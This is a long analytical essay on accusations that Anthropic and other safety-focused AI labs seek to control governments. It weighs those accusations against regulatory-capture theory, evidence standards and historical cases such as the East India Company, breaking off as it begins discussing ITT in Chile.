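# Do safety-focused AI labs seek to control governments? The accusations and the evidence

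## What the accusation says and who makes it

Critics have accused several AI companies of using warnings about the dangers of AI to gain power over governments. They most often accuse Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models. The accusers include Trump administration officials, technology investors, left-wing campaigners and a good part of the movement most worried about AI. Their accusations differ considerably. Some complain that Anthropic lobbies for rules that suit it, while Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, accused its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting personal control of the US military.

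### The labs and their warnings

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind lead the field, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. In May 2023 the heads of the three leading labs, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to Mobile World Live's *Tech leaders warn of AI extinction threat*. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the nonprofit that published the statement, now campaigns against Anthropic.

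A safety-focused lab is a frontier lab that presents reducing the dangers of AI as a main reason it exists. The label describes what a company says about itself, not necessarily how safe it is. Anthropic is the clearest case. According to Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026), former OpenAI employees, among them Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded the company in 2021 after disagreeing with OpenAI's direction, including how it released and sold its models. They made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, which requires its board to weigh a public mission against profit. OpenAI also has some claim to the label, since it began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to build AI to benefit all humanity.

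Anthropic justifies building a technology it thinks might kill everyone by arguing that powerful AI is coming whether or not any single company abstains. If a careful company quits, it leaves the lead to careless ones, but if it stays in front, it can study the most advanced systems and press for better rules. In June 2026, Anthropic applied this reasoning to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The company wrote that slowing this process would be good, but not if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up". Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* quotes this passage and attacks it as circular.

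At least some of the staff seem to mean it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. There is also an ordinary motive. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*

A sincere lab would still want influence in Washington, just as a cynical one would, because the argument for building AI only works if the careful lab stays ahead and governments listen to it. Amodei has talked of making Anthropic "the pre-eminent company" so that it can get the rest of the industry to follow.

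### Five claims

"Seeks to control governments" can mean at least five things. From weakest to strongest:

1. Influence: lawful attempts to persuade officials or voters, who stay free to refuse. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave a small number of congressional offices a draft federal AI bill. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprinted and picked apart. Congress can throw the draft away.
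2. Regulatory capture: rules or regulators consistently serving a regulated industry instead of the public, through that industry's own efforts. A textbook case is the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which for four decades until 1978 protected the established airlines and licensed no new competitor on the main long-distance routes. Ivan Sascha Sheehan, a public affairs dean, predicts something similar for AI in RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest*: audits and licences would cost so much that they would work as a moat around Anthropic.
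3. Veto over use: a supplier's power to stop a government from using a product in ways the government has chosen. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets agencies exclude a supplier on national security grounds.
4. State capture: private interests shaping a state's laws and decisions through corrupt or hidden means. A South African judicial commission concluded in 2022 that the Gupta brothers, a family of businessmen, had done this under President Jacob Zuma, to the point of having a say in who became a minister.
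5. Seizure of power: taking a government's authority by illegitimate means, by force or otherwise. Myanmar's army did so in February 2021 when it arrested the country's elected leaders. For AI companies this is mostly a worry about the future. In November 2026 Zvi, in *AI #195*, thought it possible that AI systems able to overthrow governments would arrive within a year, and also possible that they would not.

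These claims are ordered roughly by how much authority the government loses. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the stronger ones, because each requires further facts. Lobbying records show influence. To show capture, a critic must also show that the rules favoured the industry and harmed the public, and give some reason to think the lobbying made the difference. State capture requires bribery or concealment as well as a favourable result. A veto over use differs slightly, since a company can hold one without ever having shaped a law, and a government that dislikes the terms can usually buy from another supplier. A company plotting to take over a state would probably lobby, but so would nearly every large company with no such plan.

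### The critics and their interests

#### The Trump administration and its allies

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy based on fear. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) retells the accusation with approval. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown and personally lashed out at the company. Conservative commentators have made more specific accusations. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) alleges a campaign of several years to rig the industry's rules. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Hot Air, 2026) predicts that the outside auditors Amodei wants would come from groups that his associates fund or run.

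The underlying position is that heavy regulation would slow American companies and let China take the lead. The administration is not a neutral observer. It is fighting Anthropic in court over the limits on military use, and a government that wants no limits has an obvious reason to describe a supplier's refusal as a bid for control. Some officials also have money at stake. *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) notes that several have grown much richer in the past two years, partly through AI investments.

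#### Investors and makers of open models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies. A law that requires testing and approval before release, or the power to shut a model down, therefore burdens open-weight models more than models that stay on their makers' servers. The people who build and fund open models have accused Anthropic of capture for years. When Anthropic gave qualified support to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024, Garry Tan of the start-up investor Y Combinator warned that the company's customers were watching how "decelerationist" its policy staff made it. From the New World's *E/acc Cancel Culture?* endorsed the warning and named Anthropic as a fair target for a boycott. "E/acc" stands for effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

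In July 2026 Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported that OpenAI and Google signed later and Anthropic did not. The signatories have a clear commercial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, and in September it agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Huang (2026) cited the letter, which he had co-written, in the announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Some signatories also compete with Anthropic, which Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described as arguably in the strongest position of any lab.

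Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group The Midas Project, argued in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying the claim that AI warnings exist to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston is not neutral in this dispute, but he concedes that well-funded groups are pushing the warnings and that they deserve suspicion too.

#### Critics of corporate power on the left

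Critics on the left treat Anthropic as one of several powerful companies. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks Anthropic has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots do today. When the company loosened its safety policy in February 2026, she said it was dropping a "veneer of safety" that was no longer profitable, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. The consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed one lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's AI company on 12 November 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026).

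*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, published in Obsolete, objects to more than lobbying. It argues that nobody voted to build machines that could replace human workers, so asking the public how to adjust them comes too late. Amodei insists that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI, and Nash, in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to 'Surrender Human Free Will'*, quotes him calling it a terrible idea to turn government over to AI. The objection and Amodei's position could both be right, because a company can want elected governments to supervise AI and still have decided, without asking them, that AI will exist. The objection doesn't exactly match any of the five claims.

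These groups don't sell AI, but they depend on donations and readers. They campaigned for stricter control of big companies long before Anthropic existed.

#### Safety advocates who think the labs reckless

CAIS, the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and PauseAI accept Anthropic's premise that AI might kill everyone but reject the conclusion that Anthropic should therefore build it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed grievances including $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the draft bill, which would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei answered by listing costly steps Anthropic had taken, including its support for California's AI transparency law, its refusal to sell to Chinese companies and its clash with the Pentagon. Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees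 that these steps cost the company a good deal, though he thinks other considerations compelled several of them.

The advocates face the same accusation because they want binding limits on AI or an outright halt. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* describes CAIS, MIRI and their allies as attempting their own power grab. It points to MIRI's proposed international agreement, under which governments would gather AI chips into declared facilities and monitor their use. By the definitions above, campaigning for such a treaty is influence, because legislatures can refuse it. The treaty would give states a lot of power over research, which is a serious objection to the policy but not evidence that MIRI has captured anyone.

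### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition drawn from several of these groups published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Constantin (2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, names the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) as the organiser. CAIS claimed a smaller role, writing in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had "joined" the coalition, but the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to CAIS.

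The text is three sentences long. The signatories first accuse Anthropic of racing to build recursively self-improving AI even as the company warns that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They then say the company uses its safety image to win over investors, employees and the public, even though it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". Finally, they declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". A short preamble acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but singles it out for using its reputation for safety to further "commercial and political ambitions".

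CAIS supported this with specific examples. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic presents the "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude model helps build the next as a competitive strength. In February the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. According to CAIS, it also lobbied to weaken AI safety bills in California and New York. Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. Weeks earlier, after a departing researcher accused it of gambling with people's lives, the company had claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

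The website lists about 90 signatories. They include Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc under the name Beff Jezos; Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who wants to stop the race to superintelligence; and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, whose business is distributing the open models that many other signatories consider dangerous. Émile Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of the accelerationists, also signed, as did the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the head of the Authors Guild, a former prime minister of Nepal and Johnston of The Midas Project. Nobody from the Trump administration signed.

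Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, said that the members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger in a company that mistakes its own dominance for the greater good. Hendrycks has his own tie to xAI, which named him as an adviser when it launched in 2023. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, is another signatory.

Agreement among people with opposed interests usually counts for more than one faction repeating itself. But Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, attributes the breadth of this odd alliance partly to wording so vague that almost anyone could sign, and the phrase about self-serving regulation supports him. CAIS uses it to mean that Anthropic worked to weaken safety laws, while accelerationists have complained since 2024 that Anthropic wants such laws at all. The two complaints can be reconciled, since a large company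 might like rules that are tough on small rivals and easy on itself, but the signatories don't say that they mean this. The famous names don't add much on this point either. Lawrence Lessig has written at length about money in Congress, but the Fields medallists on the list have no special knowledge of lobbying.

"Amass power" is just as vague. It can mean gaining technical power by building self-improving AI before anyone else. CAIS's announcement suggests this reading by pairing the attempt to build such AI with an attempt to "consolidate power". It can also mean market power, which fits the timing and Hendrycks's talk of dominance. Because the preamble mentions political ambitions, the phrase could also mean power over the people who write the rules.

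On any of these readings, the signatories claim that Anthropic has influence and accuse it of attempting regulatory capture. A finding of capture would require a law or agency that already serves Anthropic at the public's expense, and they name none. They do not mention a veto over use, although Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was still in the courts that week. The word "quietly" describes how the company changed its own pledges, so the statement does not allege bribery or secret dealing with officials, and therefore does not allege state capture. Their opening sentence comes closest to alleging a seizure of power. It warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power, a warning they took from Anthropic.

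## What would count as evidence of capture or control

Economists and political scientists have argued for more than fifty years about how to tell whether an industry controls its regulators. Most of their cases concern railroads, truckers, oil refiners and banks. Anthropic's critics use much of this theory, but usually not the standards of evidence that later scholars added.

### Why a company might want regulation

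Many economists once assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public, and that rules that hurt consumers were mistakes. Discussions of capture usually start with the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A fiftieth-anniversary assessment in ProMarket calls that line an overclaim. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers have associated it with him ever since.

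Stigler's argument rests on the state's power to coerce people, which companies don't have. An industry can use that power by asking for cash, barriers against new rivals, measures against substitutes (butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine) or fixed prices. Cash often isn't the best option, because new firms enter the industry to share it. Stigler's example was the quota on oil imports, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but refiners would have had to split it with every newcomer. Stigler therefore proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. Sheehan's warning about a moat around Anthropic applies the same idea to AI.

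Voters put up with this because each of them loses only a little and would have to spend time finding out about it. The industry gains a lot and gives politicians votes and resources in return, such as campaign contributions or a businessman's help with fund-raising. A representative who turns down ten industries therefore makes ten determined opponents, while very few voters are grateful for the refusals.

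Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to the road. If the theory was right, states should have allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where rail journeys were long (so that trucks competed less with trains) and where the roads were good. For four-wheel trucks, all three factors had the predicted effect and together explained about half the variation between states. For six-wheel trucks, they explained only about a quarter, and the effect of road quality was too weak to distinguish from chance. The best evidence was a rule in Texas and Louisiana that is hard to explain as a way to protect the roads. Both states allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

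Stigler's article fits badly with the way people now use it in one respect, because he thought politics would favour small firms within a regulated industry, whose share of the votes is larger than their share of the market. The smallest oil refiners got import quotas worth 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest got 3.8%. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, pointed to the opposite effect. As Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains, proving a new drug safe and effective costs so much that big companies bear it far more easily than small ones, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 drove out many smaller banks. Both sets of rules may still do more good than harm. An AI safety law could therefore help or hurt the largest labs depending on how it spreads the costs, and one that exempts small developers probably doesn't do much to shield the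 largest labs from competition.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's account mostly leaves out people who support a law because they think it is right. Bruce Yandle, an economist who later became executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, included them in his. In 1976 Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to teach the regulators some economics, but many of them already knew plenty. More surprisingly, companies didn't always oppose the costly rules, and some were afraid that the economists would get rid of the rules.

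In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained this with the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers liked them too, because drinkers who couldn't buy alcohol legally on Sundays might buy it illegally. Yandle thought such alliances succeed most often when the law addresses a real public concern.

In the case of AI, safety advocates would be the Baptists and Anthropic the bootlegger. The comparison explains how a company could profit from other people's sincere fears. It doesn't show that the fears are mistaken or the law is bad, because Sunday closing laws might have both reduced drunkenness and enriched bootleggers. It also doesn't establish whether Anthropic is a bootlegger. Yandle's two groups are different people, but a safety-focused lab could employ both researchers who would back a law almost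 regardless of its effect on the company and finance staff who see that it would hurt competitors. Yandle later described the theory as "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

Yandle also attributed bad rules to regulators' preference for simple, uniform requirements, which are easy to enforce and leave less room for embarrassing mistakes. Such a rule can be expensive and suit big firms even if no company asked for it.

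### Buying the law

State capture is a more serious charge, and the economists who developed the concept also tried to measure it. *Seize the state, seize the day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) studied the countries of the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, where new private companies were helping to write the rules of a new economy. It classed a firm's effect on those rules as state capture if the firm had paid officials privately, and as influence if it had not. Both differ from administrative corruption, in which a firm bribes officials to get around existing laws, for example by paying a policeman to ignore an offence.

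*State Capture in Transition* (2018), Hellman and Kaufmann's submission to South Africa's inquiry into state capture, describes a 1999 survey that measured capture among nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries. Interviewers asked managers whether their business had been directly and significantly affected by private payments to officials meant to sway parliament, the executive, the criminal and civil courts, the central bank or political parties. Each country's level of capture was the share of its firms that reported such effects. The survey also identified "captor firms", which had made such payments themselves.

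In high-capture countries, captor firms grew more than twice as fast as other firms, but they had few advantages in low-capture countries. Overall, firms in high-capture countries grew at less than half the rate of firms elsewhere. These are correlations, and fast-growing firms may have had more money for bribes. Managers may also blame corruption for their own failures. But the researchers asked about payments rather than inferring them from who had won.

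Hellman and Kaufmann have since broadened the concept. They now think capture can be legal where a powerful elite has written the laws, citing lobbying and campaign finance as examples. *State Capture Matters* (Kaufmann, 2024) uses this broader view to build an index for 172 countries, and rich democracies score worse on it than on conventional corruption measures. Legal money may well do more damage than bribes. But if any large donation to a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on US elections but can't give to candidates) counts as state capture, then accusing a lab of state capture means little more than that it spends heavily on politics. Keeping the narrower definition avoids this problem.

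Dávid-Barrett (2023) writes in *State capture and development* that in many recent cases, captors shaped laws, put allies into the agencies that carry them out, and then weakened the courts, auditors and journalists who might have exposed them. For an AI lab, the equivalent evidence would be undisclosed payments or job offers to officials, a private say over appointments, or an attempt to disable a watchdog. Dávid-Barrett also wants proof that the captors acted deliberately, because bad laws can also result from incompetence.

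### Carpenter and Moss's test

After the financial crisis of 2008, commentators on the left and right blamed captured regulators, often with very little proof. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, of Harvard Business School, responded with a stricter standard. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that other people could show to be wrong.
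2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry acted, and meant to bring the change about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Without an account of the public interest, an accuser can call any law captured. Carpenter and Moss allow different standards, such as what democratic majorities have repeatedly chosen or a calculation of costs and benefits. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the aims of statutes that Congress has passed. That works less well for AI, where much of the dispute is over laws that don't exist yet. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and someone who puts it near zero will probably disagree about whether mandatory audits serve the public, and so about whether a company is wrong to lobby for them. The test can't resolve that disagreement, but it requires each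 side to state its assumptions.

To show that policy moved, a critic needs a comparison, such as a bill's text before and after lobbying or a regulator's enforcement record over several years. One favourable decision isn't enough, because the definition requires policy to favour the industry "consistently or repeatedly". Policy can also move towards weaker rules. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and think it accounts for most recent complaints. They mention the federal banking agencies that ruled, in the 1990s and early 2000s, that state mortgage laws didn't apply to the banks they supervised. This is called preemption, and safety advocates fear that Anthropic's draft federal bill would do something similar. Deregulation by elected legislators is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency acting alone, because voters can punish the legislators.

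Most accusations don't establish action and intent. Carpenter and Moss compare them to a murder inquiry in which the victim had quarrelled with his son a few days earlier. The police should talk to the son, but the quarrel wouldn't be enough to convict him.

Even a damning private document may prove less than it seems to. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney, who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railroads. Olney wrote that its supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and that the commission would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars quoted the letter for decades as proof that the railroads had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer expected. A leaked memo from an AI lab might likewise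 show what the company wanted, but a critic would still need the laws and decisions to show that the company got it.

This standard is hard to meet. The case of the Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest, and Carpenter and Moss say that even there the proof that the airlines caused the shift "remains elusive". They accept that their test will miss some real capture, but defend it because they think false diagnoses are currently more common. A legislator who has to vote on a bill next month can't wait for proof as a historian can, and may reasonably act on evidence that a lab has tried to bend a rule in its favor, even before it is clear whether the lab succeeded.

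Regulators can also absorb an industry's outlook through constant contact without noticing. Carpenter and Moss apply the same test to this cultural capture. An official who shares Anthropic's views might have picked them up from the company's campaigning, or might have read the same research and agreed with it. This could be capture only if the views came from the campaigning and the company set out to gain at the public's expense.

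#### Weak and strong capture

Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, special interests have made a regulation worse than it should be, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to scrap the regulation or replace it entirely.

Suppose a well-designed law on AI testing would bring the public 100 units of net benefit. If the labs lobby for loopholes that reduce the benefit to 60, the law is weakly captured and still worth having. If they turn it into a licensing scheme that shuts out competitors and leaves the public 10 units worse off than before, it is strongly captured. The distinction depends on the effect on the public, not on how selfish the lobbyists were. Carpenter and Moss accept that even a regulation written wholly to serve an industry could be weakly captured, provided it happens to do more good than harm.

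In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter say they suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. If so, some influence by Anthropic on an AI law wouldn't be surprising, and wouldn't be a good enough reason to repeal it.

### Four hypotheses about a lab

The Carpenter and Moss test is about what happened to policy. Many of the accusations are instead about a company's real aims, and to assess those it helps to list the rival explanations and what one would expect to see if each were true.

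A sincere lab wants influence mainly because it thinks AI is dangerous, a commercial lab uses safety to make money, and a mixed lab cares about both safety and money. A lab that seeks domination wants governments to be unable to refuse it, whatever its reasons. It may genuinely believe that nobody else deserves the power, which is close to Hendrycks's complaint about Anthropic.

| Hypothesis | Costly choices | Secrecy | Consistency | Outside checks |
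|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Accepts losses even when nobody is watching | Hides mainly what would be dangerous to publish | Keeps its positions when they start to hurt | Backs checks that could stop its own models |
| Commercial | Gives up only what it expects to earn back | Hides trade secrets and unflattering test results | Drops positions that become expensive | Backs checks that rivals find harder to pass |
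| Mixed | Accepts real losses up to a point | Hides business matters and some embarrassments | Keeps cheap promises and bends expensive ones | Accepts inspection but wants the last word |
| Domination | Gives up money in exchange for power | Hides capabilities, plans or deals with officials | Plans in private for things it denies in public | Evades or hollows out any check that could remove it |

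Sacrifices help to distinguish a sincere lab from a commercial one, but they are much less help in ruling out a desire for domination, since anyone who wants power badly enough will make sacrifices to get it. Amodei's list of sales that Anthropic has refused is some evidence against the view that the company only wants money, but it hardly bears on whether the company wants control. Anthropic's refusal to lift its limits on military use is especially ambiguous, because a principled supplier and a power-hungry one might both have refused.

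Inconsistency is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause unilaterally fits the commercial and mixed hypotheses better than the sincere one. But a sincere lab could have done the same if it believed that pausing would let careless rivals take the lead. That belief makes sincerity difficult to test because it can justify almost any step that keeps the company ahead.

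Whether a lab submits to outside checks is probably the best evidence of whether it seeks to dominate, but the timing matters. A lab with ambitions to rule would still behave well while governments could easily shut it down, so accepting an inspector who can only write reports is weak evidence of good intentions. It would be stronger evidence if a lab that was already very powerful accepted a check that could remove its leaders and that the lab couldn't later repeal.

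The mixed hypothesis fits nearly everything a lab might do, including both sacrifice and retreat, so seeing either one is only weak evidence for it. Treating a company of thousands as if it had a single motive is also a problem, because the researchers, the lobbyists and the chief executive may each fit a different row of the table.

### How far a piece of evidence should move anyone

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless. To update a belief, one converts the starting probability into odds and multiplies them by the ratio.

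To illustrate with made-up numbers, a reader might start with a 1% probability, or odds of 1 to 99, that a certain lab seeks domination.

- The lab lobbies for a law that would burden its rivals. Say this is three times as likely if the lab seeks domination as if it doesn't. The odds become 3 to 99, which is about 3%.
- Somebody then leaks a document in which executives discuss making the government unable to refuse them. Suppose this is 50 times as likely if the claim is true. The odds become 150 to 99, or about 60%.

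Lobbying against rivals is very weak evidence that a lab wants to control a government, because companies that don't seek to control governments also do it. A document describing a plan to take control would be much stronger evidence, but there would still be a 40% chance that the claim is false, since the document could be a forgery, a joke or one employee's bad idea.

The result also depends on the starting probability. With the same two pieces of evidence, a person who started at 0.1% would end at about 13%, and one who started at 10% would end at about 94%. Some of the disagreement about Anthropic may come from different starting probabilities rather than from anyone misreading the documents. Evidence can also lower the probability. If the lab then accepted a binding outside check, and doing so was four times as likely under innocent explanations, the 60% would fall to about 27%.

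The starting probability and the ratios both depend on the claim being tested. For mere influence, the starting probability should be close to 100%, since the large labs openly lobby. A document like Olney's letter might have a high ratio for the claim that a company hoped to control its regulator, but a much lower one for the claim that it succeeded.

Multiplying the ratio again for each new report of the same fact is a serious mistake. If two newspapers publish the leaked document and a reader counts 50 twice, the probability jumps from 60% to almost 99%, although nobody has learned anything new about the lab. With five newspapers, the combined ratio would pass 300 million. Once one paper has run the story, others will repeat it whether or not the lab is guilty, so each repetition has a ratio close to 1. A second newspaper adds evidence only if it finds out something for itself, for example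 by confirming with a former executive that the document is real. Opinions should also be counted once, so Freedom Bunker's retelling of David Sacks's accusation of fear-based regulatory capture doesn't count as a second accusation. Similarly, a company that lists the same sacrifices in every interview adds no new evidence by repeating them.

### Three common mistakes

A lab's support for a law and its opposition to the same law can't both be evidence of capture, though some critics treat support as proof and would treat opposition the same way. Suppose a lab seeking capture would support a certain bill 80% of the time and oppose it 20% of the time, while an innocent lab would support it 60% of the time and oppose it 40% of the time. Support is then about 1.3 times as likely from the lab seeking capture, which makes it slight evidence of capture. Opposition is half as likely from that lab,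 so it is evidence against capture.

Capture can work by adding rules that hurt rivals or by removing rules that bind the company itself, so it is easy to treat any support for regulation, or any opposition to it, as evidence of capture. Critics can avoid this mistake by saying beforehand which clauses a company seeking capture would want. If a lab backs the parts of a bill that burden small developers and fights the parts that would let a regulator stop its own models, that combination suggests capture. If it backs rules that bind it most tightly, that suggests the opposite. A general complaint that Anthropic is for or against regulation doesn't distinguish between these cases.

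Another mistake is to infer intent from benefit. Stigler recommended this in a later note, which Carpenter and Moss quote, writing that the intended effects of a policy "should be deduced from the actual effects". The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss give the example of limits on cotton dust in American textile mills. Once the large mills had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist Kip Viscusi presumed that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but the rule could also have survived because Congress finds it hard to change anything, or because the public liked it.

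An AI testing requirement with a high fixed cost will burden a start-up more than a company worth a trillion dollars, regardless of who wrote it or why. The advantage to the big labs is therefore only weak evidence of capture, because it would be almost as likely if they hadn't sought it. Emails showing that a lab's lobbyists chose the most expensive form of testing because start-ups couldn't afford it would be much stronger evidence.

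The third mistake is to dismiss a charge because the accuser has something to gain. Nearly all of Anthropic's accusers do, and this is a good reason to give little weight to their unsupported claims, since a rival would probably make the accusation whether or not it was true. It isn't a reason to ignore the documents they produce. In the 1990s Netscape urged the US Justice Department to act against Microsoft, which was driving Netscape's browser out of the market. Netscape had a strong commercial motive, but the courts later found that Microsoft had illegally maintained a monopoly.

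## Companies that did control governments, or tried to

A few companies have gained control of a government or tried to, and enough records survive to show how. The English East India Company conquered much of India. The American conglomerate ITT tried to keep an elected president out of office in Chile, and the Gupta family's businesses gained influence over ministers and state contracts in South Africa.

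### The East India Company

The East India Company received its charter in 1600, with a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Its aim was to make money, first from spices and later from textiles. The charter also let it found colonies and wage war, as the historian William Dalrymple explains in an essay that DT Next reprinted as *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*.

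For a century and a half, the East India Company was mostly a trading business with some forts. That changed in Bengal, a rich province of the collapsing Mughal empire. Bengal's ruler, the nawab, quarrelled with the Company and seized its settlement at Calcutta in 1756. Robert Clive, who commanded the Company's troops, made a secret deal with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's generals. At Plassey in June 1757, about 3,100 Company soldiers beat an army of roughly 50,000, much of which stood aside on Mir Jafar's orders. Mir Jafar became nawab and owed the Company enormous sums. When he fell behind on the payments, the Company replaced him, then reinstated him three years later.

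In 1765, after another victory, the Company obtained from the Mughal emperor the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The taxes paid for soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. Dalrymple puts the army at about 200,000 men by 1803, twice the size of Britain's own. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, gives 260,000 in ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026). Mukunda also notes that the Company raised taxes during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people.

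The Company used its money to gain influence in Parliament. An inquiry in the 1690s found that it had bribed politicians with its shares, and afterwards it backed sympathetic candidates. Historians give different figures for its ties to MPs. Dalrymple writes that around 40% of MPs owned its shares, while Mukunda writes that nearly a quarter of the Commons held its stock or were paid by it in the 1770s. Dalrymple's claim that one MP in 20 sat on its board is hard to believe, because that would be 28 of the 558 members and the board had only 24 directors. An MP with shares didn't necessarily vote as the Company wished, but the government did depend on the Company's money. The Company's yearly spending in Britain was equal to about a quarter of the state's.

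Parliament began to regain control when the Company nearly went bankrupt. In 1773 it lent the Company £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act, which set up a governor general and council for Bengal and named its members. A stronger bill failed in 1783 after the Company campaigned against it and George III used his influence in the House of Lords to defeat it. The India Act of 1784 put the Company's political and military business under a board of ministers. An 1813 act ended its monopoly on trade with India, and an 1833 act ended its remaining trade. The Company was still governing India in 1857, when much of its own army rebelled. The Crown took over its territory and troops in 1858, 85 years after the Regulating Act.

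Much of the evidence comes from the Company's own minutes. Srivastava's *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* uses the records of 16,740 meetings of its managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. As the Company grew through its wars, it stopped describing its authority as a privilege delegated by Crown and Parliament and began to claim it as a right of its own. The English state had until then tolerated ambiguity about the source of the Company's authority, and this claim helped end that tolerance.

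The Company seized power in Bengal. In London it had influence and, for a time, bought favours, but Parliament could always refuse it.

### ITT in Chile

In 1970, International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT) owned most of Chile's telephone company. Salvador Allende, the Marxist candidate for president, planned to nationalise it. ITT wanted Allende to lose or, if he won, to pay well for the telephone company.

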